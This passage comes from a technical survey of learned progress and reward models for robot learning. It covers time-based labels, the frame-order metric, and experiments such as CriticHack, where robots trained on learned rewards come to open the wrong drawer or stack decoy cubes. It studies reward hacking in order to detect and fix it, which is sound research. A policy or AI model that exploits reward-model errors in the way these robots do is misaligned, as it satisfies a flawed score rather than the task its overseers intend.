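| VIP | Current image and goal image | Order of frames in successful recordings |
| GVL | Shuffled frames of a whole video, task description | None required; example videos with t/T labels are optional |
| VLAC | Images from two moments, task description | Relative time label |
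| SARM | A short or sparse history of frames | Marked stages, with time-based labels |
| RoboReward | Video, task description | Scores from 1 to 5 |
| Robometer | Eight frames of a video, task description | t/T for successes, preferences between videos, reversed clips |

RoboReward depends least on elapsed time. Liang and colleagues explain that its training data include evaluations of robot policies, and that its developers simulated failures by pairing videos with different instructions. For example, a video of a robot picking up a spoon becomes a failure when paired with the instruction to pick up a fork.

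Robometer combines several kinds of supervision because t/T has no meaning for a failed attempt. Given a successful and a failed recording of the same task, the model is trained to rank the success higher, much as T-REX was trained on rankings. Robometer uses the same number of frames from each video so that the model can't use length to judge quality.

### Why a clock fits the labels

Training penalizes the gap between a model's output and t/T. A program that counted frames and had the recording's length could match t/T exactly without using the images. A model that receives the whole video has both pieces of information. A model that runs while the robot is working doesn't have T, but it can still get close by counting steps. If every demonstration lasts 100 steps, dividing the step count by 100 gives perfect labels. If demonstrations last 80, 100 or 120 steps, the labels at step 60 are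 0.75, 0.6 and 0.5, so a guess of 0.62 is off by at most 0.13.

The model can also predict elapsed time from anything in the picture that tracks it, such as a wall clock or a shadow crossing the table. A battery gauge that runs down at a steady rate works equally well, since the model can learn that lower readings come later.

Ma and colleagues found a similar shortcut in a model they had not trained on time labels. They gave Gemini 1.5 Pro the frames of robot videos in order and asked how complete the task was at each one. It tended to produce steadily rising numbers for every video, often regardless of the task description and how well the robot was doing. They suspect this tendency comes from earlier training on ordered video.

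Their remedy, GVL, shuffles the frames so the model can't use a frame's position as a clue, and tells it only which frame came first. Without that starting point, many videos would look just as plausible in reverse. Even after shuffling, a wall clock in the picture would reveal the order.

Time labels can also be wrong because people work at different speeds. If one demonstrator grasps a cup at step 30 of 100 and another at step 60 of 120, the same scene has labels of 0.3 and 0.5, and a model trained to minimize squared error predicts 0.4. SARM reduces this problem by assigning fixed progress values to the start and end of each marked stage. Some operators also leave the recording running after the task is done. If the last 20 of 100 frames show a finished task, their labels still climb from 0.81 to 1. Liang and colleagues checked ten recordings from each of their data sources to find when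 the task actually ended.

### When time labels are valid

*Rethink Before You Execute* (Ye, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives two conditions for using elapsed time as a progress label. The scene must look different at every point in a recording, and progress must never reverse. Stirring a pot fails the first condition because the spoon keeps returning to the same place, and dropping an object fails the second.

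Their own system uses a small monitor trained on t/T. The robot plans a sequence of actions, and the monitor estimates whether the next few would advance the task quickly enough. If not, the robot discards the rest of the plan and makes a new one.

To see what happens when the condition fails, Ye and colleagues took demonstrations of a robot picking up drinks and added a reversed copy to the end of each one, so the robot completes the task and then appears to undo it. Each scene occurs twice, with labels that add up to 1. For example, a scene a tenth of the way through the combined demonstration is labeled 0.1 the first time and 0.9 the second.

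A model that relied only on the current image could do no better than answering 0.5 everywhere. The monitor could have done much better, because its inputs included the step number and the labels still rose steadily with time. Yet after training on these sequences, its predictions did not correlate with the labels. Ye and colleagues conclude that the monitor normally relies on the scene's appearance and doesn't count steps.

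This is useful evidence against the simplest worry about time labels, but it comes from one small network and one task. The monitor did not learn to count steps when the images contradicted the step count. In ordinary demonstrations the two agree, so the monitor could still rely partly on each. On a task where the robot opens a microwave, the monitor's estimates became more optimistic in the harder stages, and Ye and colleagues added a running correction. Partly following elapsed time would produce this optimism, but other errors could too.

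The two parts of the condition prevent different problems. If every moment looks different, a model can fit the labels, but the labels may still be wrong. Suppose a robot picked up the drinks and then put them back, with a wall clock in view so that no two moments looked alike. A model could fit every label by reading the clock, and would predict rising progress while the robot undid its work. Only the requirement that progress never reverses excludes this recording. Even a recording that meets both parts of the condition does not show whether a model has learned to read the clock or to recognize the task.

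### A dropped cup

Suppose a robot has to put a cup on a shelf, which takes five stages: reach, grasp, lift, carry and place. In one recording, it drops the cup on the way, starts again and succeeds. True progress is the share of the five stages that are complete at a given moment. The last column shows what a model would learn from this recording if it used only the current image and minimized squared error.

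| Step | What happens | True progress | Time label | Image-only model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reaches the cup | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.35 |
| 2 | Grasps it | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.45 |
| 3 | Lifts it | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.55 |
| 4 | Carries it | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 5 | Drops it and pulls back | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 6 | Reaches the cup again | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.35 |
| 7 | Grasps it again | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.45 |
| 8 | Lifts it | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.55 |
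| 9 | Carries it | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.65 |
| 10 | Places it on the shelf | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The drop undoes 0.8 of the task, but the time label rises by 0.1, as it does at every step. Under the relative label, the drop counts as completing a sixth of the remaining work. The time label is off by 0.25 on average.

The image-only model does assign a lower value when the cup falls, because it gives similar scenes similar values. But it also scores a dropped cup (0.5) above a grasped one (0.45), since the dropped cup appears only at the halfway point. Adding clean demonstrations only partly fixes this. With nine more five-step recordings that contain no drop, the value of grasping the cup becomes 0.41, close to its true progress, but the dropped cup stays at 0.5 because it never appears in the new recordings.

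A model needs examples of falling progress to learn that a drop is bad. Robometer gets some by playing part of a successful clip forward and then backward, with labels that fall during the backward part. A model that only counts frames can't fit these labels, because the count keeps rising, but a model that reads a wall clock in the picture still can, because the clock runs backward too. Reversed video also looks different from a real mistake. A falling cup, for example, doesn't retrace the path of the hand that lifted it. Wang and colleagues similarly object that reversal can produce physically implausible sequences and may miss how real mistakes and recoveries unfold.

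### Scoring a model by frame order

Ma and colleagues also introduced a widely used test for progress models, value-order correlation. It ranks a video's frames by predicted progress and measures how well that ranking matches their actual order. A score of 1 means a perfect match, and −1 means exactly reversed order.

On a clean, successful video, a perfect progress model and a frame counter both score 1 because the test's answer key is elapsed time. On a video with a mistake, the counter scores higher. In the dropped-cup recording, it still scores 1, while a model whose progress estimates were correct at every step would score only 0.52.

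Ma and colleagues saw this weakness when they gave Gemini the frames in order. The scores went up and no longer distinguished successful attempts from failures. With shuffled frames, they could use the same measure to detect success, since the frames of a failed attempt are harder to put back in order. On six simulated tasks, they classified 71% of attempts correctly by treating any score below 0.5 as a failure.

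Liang and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that how well a model orders frames is a poor guide to how well it recognizes failure. They trained versions of Robometer with different kinds of supervision and measured each version's order correlation on successful videos. They also measured whether its final rewards correctly ranked failed, mediocre and successful attempts at the same task, on a scale from −1 (every pair wrong) to 1 (every pair right).

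| Test set | Supervision | Order correlation | Ranking of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated tasks | Progress labels only | 0.96 | 0.63 |
| Simulated tasks | Preferences added | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| Simulated tasks | Failed attempts added | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| Real scenes new to the model | Progress labels only | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| Real scenes new to the model | Preferences added | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Real scenes new to the model | Failed attempts added | 0.94 | 0.64 |

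In the real scenes, the ranking score doubled while the order correlation barely changed. Liang and colleagues also fine-tuned an ordinary vision-language model on a third dataset, of robot failures and corrections. On that dataset, the model had a higher order correlation than Robometer without fine-tuning (0.73 against 0.65), but a much lower ranking score (0.10 against 0.44). It also gave successes and failures almost the same final reward.

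Order correlation is still useful for finding models that don't work at all. When Ma and colleagues showed Gemini one frame at a time, it scored −0.08 on a set of robot demonstrations where GVL scored 0.74. A low score on a good demonstration suggests that the model is failing, but the cause may be how the demonstration was filmed. Many low-scoring videos in a large household dataset had poor camera angles or hidden objects.

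### Eight presses of a button

Some tasks repeat the same scene even when nothing goes wrong. *ProgressCompass* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which shares several authors with the survey, introduced a benchmark of such tasks. The team chose 24 robot tasks by hand, took five recordings of each, and marked 552 intervals in which the robot carries out one step.

The current image leaves out three kinds of information in these tasks. When a robot has to return a block to its original place, the image may not show where that was. When it inserts the second of three tubes, the image may not show whether the first is in place. When it presses a button eight times, the image looks much the same at every press.

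In one recording of the button task, a progress model gave all eight presses nearly the same value, although true progress rose by 12.5 points out of 100 with each press. No model given only the current image could do much better. If the scenes just before the eight presses are identical and equally common, their true progress ranges from 0 to 87.5 points, and the best single estimate is off by 25 points on average.

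A frame counter would have done well here, because the number of presses rises with time. The model instead produced a flat line because it was responding to the scene and didn't track how many times the scene had occurred. Training on time labels evidently doesn't always produce a model that tracks time.

The researchers then tested whether five models would do better if they were given the current step. In the first run, each model received the instruction for the whole task. In the second, it received a handwritten instruction for the current step, and the researchers placed its estimate at that step's true position in the task. In the third, each step started where the model's estimate for the previous step had ended. The table gives the average error in points out of 100.

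| Model | Whole-task instruction | Current step, true position | Current step, own position |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProgressLM | 18.0 | 4.2 | 16.7 |
| Robo-Dopamine | 15.6 | 3.4 | 4.7 |
| Robometer | 25.4 | 4.9 | 11.4 |
| TOPReward | 31.0 | 6.7 | 9.4 |
| VLAC | 24.4 | 4.5 | 17.1 |

The second run cut errors by 77% to 82%, but much of that gain comes from giving the models the true position. A recording has 4.6 steps on average, so one step covers about 22 points. If progress is even within each step, a program that always guessed the middle of the current step would be off by about 5.4 points, and four of the five models did only somewhat better. The third run is a fairer test of what the models can do with the right instruction, although people still marked where each step began and ended. All five models improved in that run, by 7% to 70%.

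Training on time labels can't fully explain the errors in the first run, because TOPReward had the largest error and wasn't trained on them. It prompts an existing vision-language model to judge whether the video completes the task and uses the probability of the answer "true".

The recordings in the main test also can't show whether a model is just tracking elapsed time, because one of the test's two measures is again the correlation with frame order. The researchers therefore made 15 extra cases in which the video and the instruction don't match. In one group, they cut the video short and kept the instruction, so a model that always reports 100% at the end of a video would do so before the task was finished. TOPReward was off by 50.3 points in these cases and Robometer by 32.7. In another group, the instruction came from an unrelated task, so the correct progress was zero throughout. Robo-Dopamine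 was off by 49.1 points. Fifteen cases is a small sample, but tests like these can separate progress from elapsed time better than complete, correctly labeled videos, which can't separate them at all.

The proposed remedy is also called ProgressCompass. One vision-language model names the current step and describes how the scene should look when that step is finished. Robometer estimates progress within the step, and a second vision-language model checks whether the step is complete before the system moves on. This cut Robometer's average error from 25.4 to 9.3 points without retraining it. When the checking model no longer received the description of the finished step, the error rose to 17.5, so much of the improvement depended on having a specific outcome to check.

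### Real mistakes and recoveries

For *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery*, Wang and colleagues recorded 3,156 episodes, about 15.7 hours, of one type of robot doing two jobs. In the first, it turns parcels label-side up and pushes them away. In the second, it picks up medicine bottles, shows their codes to a camera and puts them in a basket. People marked the stages of each job and the frames showing errors, such as an empty grasp or a dropped object. Errors occur in 263 episodes, but every episode ends in success.

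Each stage covers a fixed amount of progress, and the progress label rises steadily within it until a mistake begins. During the mistake, the label falls as fast as it had been rising, but not below zero. It then rises at whatever rate brings it to the stage's final value when the stage ends. Suppose the label is at 0.4 and has been rising by 0.01 per frame when a 10-frame mistake begins. The label falls to 0.3. If the stage ends at 0.5, 10 frames after the mistake is over, the label rises by 0.02 per frame during those 10 frames.

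Unlike t/T, these labels fall when the robot makes a mistake, but the size of the fall depends on how long the mistake lasts, not on how much progress it undoes. A slow fumble that changes nothing can lower the label more than a quick drop that sends the robot back to the start. In the dropped-cup example, if progress had been rising by 0.2 per step, a one-step drop would lower the label only from 0.8 to 0.6, even though the robot has to start again. Wang and colleagues describe the labels as a proxy for setbacks and recovery.

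Their model, REMORA, keeps a memory of earlier frames and predicts a probability for each of 201 levels of progress. When two levels are plausible, such as when a robot holds a bottle it may or may not have scanned, the model chooses the one closer to its previous estimate. They compared REMORA with SARM, which they trained on the same labels.

| Job | Model | Average error, points out of 100 | Rank correlation with labels |
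|---|---|---|---|
| Parcels | REMORA | 1.10 | 0.999 |
| Parcels | SARM | 1.77 | 0.988 |
| Bottles | REMORA | 3.31 | 0.959 |
| Bottles | SARM | 3.47 | 0.978 |

The bottle results show more about how the models handle mistakes, because 25 of the 120 bottle test episodes contain one, compared with 1 of the 196 parcel episodes. On bottles, REMORA and SARM were about equally accurate, and SARM ordered the frames better. REMORA's main advantage was a much smoother estimate. Choosing the level closest to the previous estimate made a large difference to REMORA's accuracy on bottles. When it output the middle of its predicted distribution instead, its error rose to 6.04.

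The rank correlation in this table compares predictions with the labels, not with frame order, so that a model isn't penalized for correctly reporting a setback. A model could miss most of the setbacks and still have a low average error, because the bottle data has only about 3% as many frames with a marked mistake as frames with stage labels. The study didn't include a model trained on plain t/T labels, so it doesn't show how much harm those labels do. That comparison would be easy to run on the same recordings.

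### The case for time labels

The main argument for time labels is that anyone with a video of a completed task can label every frame without watching it. VLAC's training data include more than 3,000 hours of video of people and 1,200 hours of public robot recordings, far more than anyone is likely to annotate stage by stage. *SARM2* (2026) describes the alternatives as a trade-off: models that use the stages of a specific task are accurate but need new annotations for each task, while general vision-language models are too coarse for long, detailed work. To avoid this trade-off, it divides all tasks into the same small set of basic actions.

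Many robot demonstrations also come close to meeting the condition for valid labels. A skilled operator who puts a cup on a shelf passes through distinct scenes and rarely goes backward. To predict the labels well on such recordings, a model has to recognize the stages of the task, unless it can count frames or find a clock. The results for Robometer suggest that models learn something about the task. The version trained with only progress labels had no failed attempts in its training data, yet it scored 0.63 at ranking simulated attempts. A model that only counted frames would have no basis for ranking attempts of equal length.

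Even a rough estimate of progress can be useful if it helps a robot notice that it is stuck. Ye and colleagues' monitor raised success at opening a simulated microwave from 53% to 83%, with 100 attempts per method. On a real robot packing hand cream, success rose from 50% to 63%, but that is only four more successes in 30 attempts and could be luck. In an easier real task, taking drinks, the robot succeeded just as often while making 27% fewer plans. Policies trained directly on progress rewards often improve too, though this training makes them more likely to exploit the progress model's mistakes.

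## What robots learn from progress rewards

The tests in the previous section mostly scored recordings, without training a robot on the scores. Zhang and colleagues warn that a model can estimate progress accurately and still be unsuitable for controlling a robot.

### Robots that improved

Several real robots have improved a great deal by training on such scores. In the *RoboReward* trials, a robot arm started with a policy learned from demonstrations and practiced two tasks, putting a toy monkey on a towel and pulling out a drawer. The model scored the video of each attempt from 1 to 5, and the arm received that score as its reward. *RoboReward* also trained policies on a person's judgments and on scores from Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a general-purpose vision-language model for robotics, and measured success over 20 attempts per task.

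| Source of the reward | Toy monkey | Drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5% | 10% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

RoboReward, the better reward, was also more accurate. On a benchmark with the same five-point scale, it was off by 0.67 points on average, compared with 0.91 for Gemini. In simulation, a reward model's accuracy on held-out recordings had a correlation of 0.83 with the success of policies trained on it.

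Liang and colleagues had similar success with Robometer. Their robot had to take a bowl out of a crowded dish rack and put it on the table, and its success rate rose from 20% to 85% after about 40 minutes of practice. Each step of an attempt earned

reward = −1 + estimated progress

where progress lies between 0 and 1. When Robometer's estimated probability of success passed 0.6, the program ended the attempt and waived the −1 for that step. Until then no step can earn more than zero, so the robot gains nothing by hovering near the finish, unlike the player in the corridor example who received each state's value as a reward. But this design relies heavily on the success estimate, because a mistaken "success" spares the robot the cost of all the remaining steps.

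### Rewards for failed attempts

Liang and colleagues also trained a robot on the bowl task with the smaller of the two RoboReward models, ending an attempt whenever the model gave the top score. During training, RoboReward marked 6 real successes and 45 failed attempts as successful, so 45 of its positives were false. Robometer marked 18 real successes and no failures as successful. RoboReward often gave the top score when the robot moved something other than the bowl. The robot's success rate still rose from 20% to 55%, so the false positives slowed learning without stopping it.

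They did stop it in a task with two stages, where the robot had to put corn in a pot and then put the lid on. The robot tended to drop the corn near the pot, and RoboReward often gave this the top score, which moved the robot on to the second stage. The robot's success rate stayed at 20% with RoboReward, compared with 70% after training with Robometer.

In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot using an ordinary vision-language model's yes-or-no output as the only reward. The model classified whether each video showed a completed task. When the robot had to pick up a nut and fit it in place, the reward rose during training while true success stayed at zero. The model often classified the task as complete too early, for example when the robot had only picked up the object.

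Random false positives would do much less harm than false positives that all reward one behavior the robot can repeat. Suppose the model rewards every success and a random tenth of the failures. A policy that succeeds with probability p then earns p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.1 + 0.9p on average, so it still gains by succeeding more often. But if the model always rewards lifting the nut, a robot that lifts it every time already earns the maximum and gains nothing by fitting it in place.

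Gumbsch and colleagues reduced these errors by rewriting the instruction given to the model. A second vision-language model proposes new wordings, and the program tests each one on clips from a few labeled demonstrations, weighting the false-positive rate 100 times as heavily as the rate of missed successes. In a can-moving task, the best wording cut false positives from 26.1% of unfinished clips to none, but it also reduced the share of finished clips the model recognized from 100% to 68.8%.

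The program chose the wording on those same clips, so the zero doesn't show how the model would evaluate new behavior. Better evidence comes from the policies trained with the new wordings, which generally did better in simulation. A real robot that learned to put a lid on a pot also did about as well as one trained with a hand-written test for success.

### Opening the wrong drawer

In these cases, the problem was visible in a disappointing success rate. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows that a particular failure can become more common while the success rate rises.

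In the main task, a simulated robot has to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer is already partly open. An attempt succeeds if the middle drawer ends at least 54 mm open. A failed attempt counts as a wrong-object failure if the upper drawer opens more than 20 mm further. All remaining attempts count as other failures, in which the robot usually achieves very little. The labels come from the simulator's record of the drawers' positions, which the reward model doesn't receive.

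The robot started with a diffusion policy, which produces actions by refining random noise in several steps. The policy had learned from demonstrations and never from a learned reward. Luo and colleagues then trained it for 5,040 attempts per run, using Robometer's estimated probability of success at the end of each attempt as the reward. As a control, they repeated the training with a reward for true completion, measured by how far the middle drawer opened, up to 54 mm.

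They tested every policy on the same 512 random seeds. Before this training, the robot succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. The table shows the changes in percentage points, averaged over five runs for Robometer, five for true completion, and three for each of the others.

| Training reward | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer's success estimate | +10.2 | +10.9 |
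| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer's published recipe | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| True completion | +13.9 | +1.6 |

The starting policy, training method and number of attempts were the same, so the difference must come from the reward. The small rise under true completion is within the margin of error. The published recipe, which combines progress with early stopping and worked well with the bowl, failed here because the success estimate is unreliable for these drawers. In a related experiment, the estimate passed 0.6 in 89% of wrong-object failures but only 73% of successes.

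The problem also appeared on a real robot. Luo and colleagues built a full-size copy of the cabinet and ran the simulation-trained policies on it, with 120 attempts for each condition. The robot opened the wrong drawer in 8.3% of attempts with the starting policy, 24.2% after training with Robometer and 10.0% after training on true completion. The last two rates differ by 14.2 points (95% interval 4.2 to 25.0). The robot succeeded in 10.8% of attempts with the starting policy, 17.5% after Robometer training and 20.0% after true-completion training.

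### Why the usual checks passed

Someone training this robot would probably check that its success rate rises and that the reward model separates successes from failures. AUROC is a standard measure of that separation. It is the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

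On the starting policy's attempts, Robometer had an AUROC of 0.850, which looks good. But it was 0.914 against other failures and only 0.539 against wrong-object failures. There were 352 other failures and 72 wrong-object failures, so the overall figure is mostly a measure of the easier comparison:

(352/424) × 0.914 + (72/424) × 0.539 = 0.850

Luo and colleagues tested what Robometer was responding to by scoring the same videos with different instructions. With "pick up the cup", nearly all the scores fell close to zero, so the model does use the instruction to identify the kind of task. But with "open the top drawer", attempts that opened the middle drawer still scored higher on average (0.75) than those that opened the top one (0.60). Robometer mainly rewarded opening a drawer, which accompanies success in this task but isn't the whole goal.

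### Which outcomes become more common

A short calculation shows how success and wrong-object failures can rise together. Let pᵢ be the share of attempts with outcome i before training, qᵢ its share afterward, and rᵢ its reward. Suppose training seeks reward while paying a price for departing from the original behavior. It then maximizes

Σ qᵢrᵢ − β Σ qᵢ log(qᵢ/pᵢ)

The second sum is the KL divergence, which is zero if the shares don't change and grows as they move away from where they began. The number β sets the price. At the best solution, moving a little probability from one outcome to another can't raise the total, so rᵢ − β log(qᵢ/pᵢ) must be the same for every outcome. Solving for qᵢ gives

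qᵢ = pᵢ × exp(rᵢ/β) / Z

where Z is the sum of pᵢ × exp(rᵢ/β) over all outcomes, which makes the new shares add up to 1.

If β is large, the shares change only slightly, and an outcome becomes more common exactly when its reward is above the average for all attempts. A wrong-object failure can therefore become more common even if it scores lower than a success. Most of the robot's early attempts are poor, which keeps the average low.

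The next table applies the formula to the drawer task with β = 0.5. Luo and colleagues measured the shares and average scores, except the score for other failures, which is calculated from the overall average of 0.32.

| Outcome | Share before | Average score | exp(score/0.5) | Share × exp | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17% | 0.64 | 3.60 | 0.61 | 29% |
| Wrong-object failure | 14% | 0.61 | 3.39 | 0.47 | 23% |
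| Other failure | 69% | 0.18 | 1.43 | 0.99 | 48% |

The measured shares after training were about 27%, 25% and 48%. A different β would have given a worse match, and the calculation assumes that all attempts with the same outcome have the same score. Real training can also produce behavior that the starting policy never showed, which no reweighting of old attempts can predict. The formula is more useful for predicting the direction of a change than its size.

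Stronger optimization makes small differences between the top scores matter. With β = 0.05, other failures almost disappear, leaving 69% successes and 31% wrong-object failures. Luo and colleagues also tested a second starting policy, already trained on learned rewards. Its wrong-object failures scored 0.70 on average, higher than the 0.63 average for its successes. This policy began with 23% successes and 17% wrong-object failures, but with the same β, the formula gives 25% successes and 75% wrong-object failures.

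Something similar happened when the researchers limited training to choosing among 24 fixed noise sequences for this second policy. In one run, successes fell from 12 to 4 out of 64 attempts, and wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54. Checking the success rate would have revealed the problem. The drawer problem is easiest to miss earlier in training, when there are still many poor attempts that can turn into both successes and wrong-object failures.

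### Predictions for stacking cubes

Luo and colleagues tested the rule on a second task, making their predictions before training. The robot had to put a bright red cube on a wooden block while a decoy cube stood nearby. The starting policy chose a cube mostly by its position, so whenever it stacked the decoy, it gave up a chance to stack the target. The scores of decoy stacks should therefore be compared with those of target stacks, not with the score of the average attempt.

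Robometer gave higher scores when the robot stacked the cube from the second of the two positions, whichever cube was there. Position affected the score more than the choice of cube did when the decoy was nearly the same red as the correct cube, but less when the decoy was blue. The researchers predicted that the robot would stack the wrong cube more often only if a near-red decoy was always in the second position.

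| Position of the target | Decoy | Prediction | Wrong stacks before | Wrong stacks after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Near-red | Increase | 20% | 69% |
| Second | Near-red | No increase | 18% | 0% |
| First | Near-red in some attempts, blue in others | No increase | 18% | 0% |

All three predictions were correct. In the third arrangement, the policy learned one preference for both decoys, and the blue decoy's low scores were enough to shift that preference toward the target's position.

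The first two arrangements differ only in the cubes' positions. When the target was in the second position, the robot trained with Robometer's rewards stacked it in more than 80% of attempts, although the model was largely rewarding the position. A high success rate in that arrangement is therefore weak evidence that the robot had learned to look for the bright red cube.

The same comparison can serve as a check before training. It involves running the starting policy, labeling the outcomes and comparing the average score of wrong-object failures with that of the attempts they compete with. These experiments used 120 to 512 attempts, which a person can label from video if there is no simulator. The check was right for all nine combinations of task, starting policy and reward, and the researchers had made seven of those predictions before training. On videos of the starting policy on the real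 robot, wrong-object failures averaged 0.59, compared with 0.10 for all attempts, so the check would have given a warning there too.

The check depends on knowing which failures to look for and which attempts they would replace. In the first stacking arrangement, both comparisons give the same warning, but in other cases the wrong comparison could give the wrong answer.

### Putting the other objects back

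Luo and colleagues also repaired the reward without labels. After each simulated attempt, their program returns every object not named in the instruction to its starting position. It then redraws the video frames, with the robot and the named object unchanged, and gives them to Robometer. If the robot opened the upper drawer, the new frames show that drawer closed, so the robot gets little credit for opening it.

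In the drawer task, this lowered the average score of wrong-object failures from 0.61 to 0.19, while the average for successes fell only from 0.64 to 0.61. Training on the repaired reward raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by only 1.9, almost the same changes as training on true completion. On the real robot, the trained policies opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of attempts. In the stacking arrangement that had gone wrong, success rose from 19% to 82% and wrong stacks disappeared.

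Redrawing the frames without moving anything back didn't help, so the improvement comes from resetting the objects. A simpler rule, which gave no reward if any unnamed object moved more than 1 mm, made the drawer policy much worse. The robot had nudged another drawer in 85 of its 88 original successes, so the rule removed the reward for nearly all of them. After training with this rule, the robot succeeded in only 25 of 512 attempts.

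The repair requires a simulator that can restore past states and a way to tell which objects the instruction names. It would also work poorly on tasks where the robot has to move something the instruction doesn't mention, such as an obstacle. The repaired policies tested on real robots had trained entirely in simulation, so the method doesn't yet help a robot that learns only from real attempts.

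### Why some trials went better

Robometer and RoboReward appear in both the successes and the failures, so the choice of model alone can't explain the difference. One difference is the final success rate. A high rate is more reassuring than a rising one because it leaves less room for hidden failures. With Robometer, the bowl robot succeeded in 85% of attempts, so it failed in only 15%. The drawer robot in CriticHack succeeded in about 27% of attempts after Robometer training, which left room for a large increase in wrong-object failures.

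Side effects can occur even when the success rate is high, because a robot may open both drawers and still count as successful. Luo and colleagues counted every attempt that opened the upper drawer, including successful ones. The share of these attempts rose 15.7 points under Robometer and 5.0 points under true completion.

Results also depend on which mistakes the robot can make. Robometer gave no false positives in the bowl task, where most of the other objects in the scene were of different kinds. In CriticHack, the robot could perform the right action on the wrong drawer, or on a cube of almost the same color. Liang and colleagues do report one success with similar objects, in a task where a robot had to put an ice cream cone on the pink plate among plates of several colors. They used Robometer to choose among six predicted futures before each group of actions, and the success rate rose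 from 20% to 70%. The gain was only five successes in ten attempts, and choosing among six options gives the robot less opportunity to exploit errors than thousands of training attempts do.

The drawer results are also compatible with the link between accuracy and success in the *RoboReward* experiments. Those experiments compared an untrained model with versions at different stages of training, so an improvement in overall accuracy probably meant fewer mistakes of many kinds. In CriticHack's drawer task, Robometer already separated the starting policy's successes from its failures well overall, but it confused successes with one kind of failure. Across the five runs limited to 24 noise sequences, Robometer's AUROC for separating successes from wrong-object failures had a correlation of only 0.10 with the change in those failures. A measure based on the rule, of whether noise sequences with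 higher rewards also produce more wrong-object failures, had a correlation of 0.80 with that change. Five runs are too few for precise correlations, but the rule's measure has an advantage over AUROC because it accounts for what the robot could do instead.

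## Extra information that separates goals from by-products

The repaired drawer reward in the previous section worked by putting back every object that the instruction didn't mention, which used information that no recording of the task contains. People can also supply such information by naming what matters, marking it, demonstrating it separately or rearranging the scene. Recordings and the places people live in also contain evidence that a rule based on rising variables doesn't use.

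### Naming the variables that matter

*Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to identify the state variables relevant to an instruction. The robot carries a coffee mug past a table, a laptop and a person, and the recorded state has 19 numbers for positions and the rotation of the robot's hand. Given "Stay away from the laptop", the language model should mark the positions of the hand and the laptop as relevant and everything else as irrelevant.

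The program learns a reward from demonstrations by maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, with an added penalty. In each recorded state s, it takes each irrelevant variable j in turn, adds a random number between 0 and 1 to it, and measures how much the reward changes:

penalty = sum over states and irrelevant variables of |r(s with variable j changed) − r(s)|

Training then minimizes the error in explaining the demonstrations plus λ times the average penalty. If the reward is a weighted sum, randomly changing variable j by an average of 0.5 in either direction changes the reward by an average of 0.5 × |wⱼ|. The penalty is therefore a sparsity penalty that applies only to the irrelevant variables.

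In the earlier example of a counter that ticks ten times for every point, an ordinary sparsity penalty put all the weight on the counter. If the penalty applies only to the counter's weight, the solution with the lowest penalty puts all the weight on the score.

A simpler approach is to set the irrelevant variables to zero before computing the reward. This worked with perfect masks but did poorly with masks from the language model. The reward can't use a relevant variable that was zeroed by mistake, but it can still use one that was only penalized if the demonstrations strongly support it.

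In simulation, Hwang and colleagues tested whether each reward picked the better of two recorded movements. A model that received the instruction only as an extra input needed, on average, 4.7 times as many demonstrations to match Masked IRL. With a real robot, they used the rewards to choose among recorded movements, and Masked IRL's choices fell short of the best movement by 45% less than the other model's. They didn't train a policy, and choosing among existing recordings gives little opportunity to exploit a reward's errors.

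People also give incomplete instructions, such as "Stay away" or "Table". For these, a language model receives the demonstration and the shortest path between the same endpoints, and suggests a full command that would explain the difference. If the arm bends away from the table, the command is probably "Stay away from the table". The suggestions included the right command 76.4% of the time.

| Instruction | Share of marked variables that were relevant | Share of relevant variables that it marked |
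|---|---|---|
| Incomplete | 53% | 91% |
| Clarified | 71% | 88% |
| Complete | 79% | 100% |

If the model marks an irrelevant variable as relevant, the penalty doesn't apply to it, so a by-product may stay in the reward. Missing a relevant variable is worse, because the penalty then pushes the reward away from the goal. With clarified instructions, the model missed about one relevant variable in eight. The reward tests used the most accurate of five rounds of clarification, so their results somewhat overstate how well the method works.

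A mask can't correct a reward that uses the right variable in the wrong way. The feeding robot's reward had this problem, so removing irrelevant variables by hand didn't help, and penalizing them wouldn't have helped either.

### Marking objects in the room

Camera images have no list of named variables to choose from. In CIVIL, Dai and colleagues instead let people stick small printed markers on the objects that matter and talk while they demonstrate. A camera tracks the markers, and a vision model finds the objects that the person mentions. Training then has two phases:

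1. The program blacks out everything in the images except the marked or mentioned objects. A policy learns to copy the person's actions from these images, and part of its internal representation has to match the markers' positions.
2. A second network learns to produce the same representation from the full images, so the robot needs no markers or speech when it works alone.

Even if a cup always stands next to a bowl, the policy can't learn to reach for the spot beside the bowl, because the first phase hides the bowl. But the bowl is visible again in the second phase, where the second network could use it to locate the cup. The person can prevent this by recording the marked objects in new arrangements, without demonstrating the task again.

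The researchers planted by-products in four real-robot tasks. In one, a yellow cup always stood behind the red button during training but not during testing. CIVIL succeeded more often than two other imitation methods in all four tasks.

Ten people also spent five minutes per method teaching a robot to put a cup under a coffee machine. They recorded about 9 demonstrations with markers and speech, and about 11 without. Policies trained on equal amounts of teaching time succeeded in more than 77% of tests with CIVIL and about 40% with ordinary copying. Greater precision probably explains part of this gain. Even though the cup always started in the same place, ordinary copying failed to pick it up in 48% of tests, compared with 15% for CIVIL.

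Dai and colleagues warn that people may forget an important object or mention an irrelevant one, but they didn't test how much these mistakes matter. A forgotten object would be black throughout the first phase, much like a variable that a faulty mask sets to zero. CIVIL learns a policy directly, so its results show that marking objects improves behavior, but not that it would fix a learned reward.

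### Demonstrating one feature at a time

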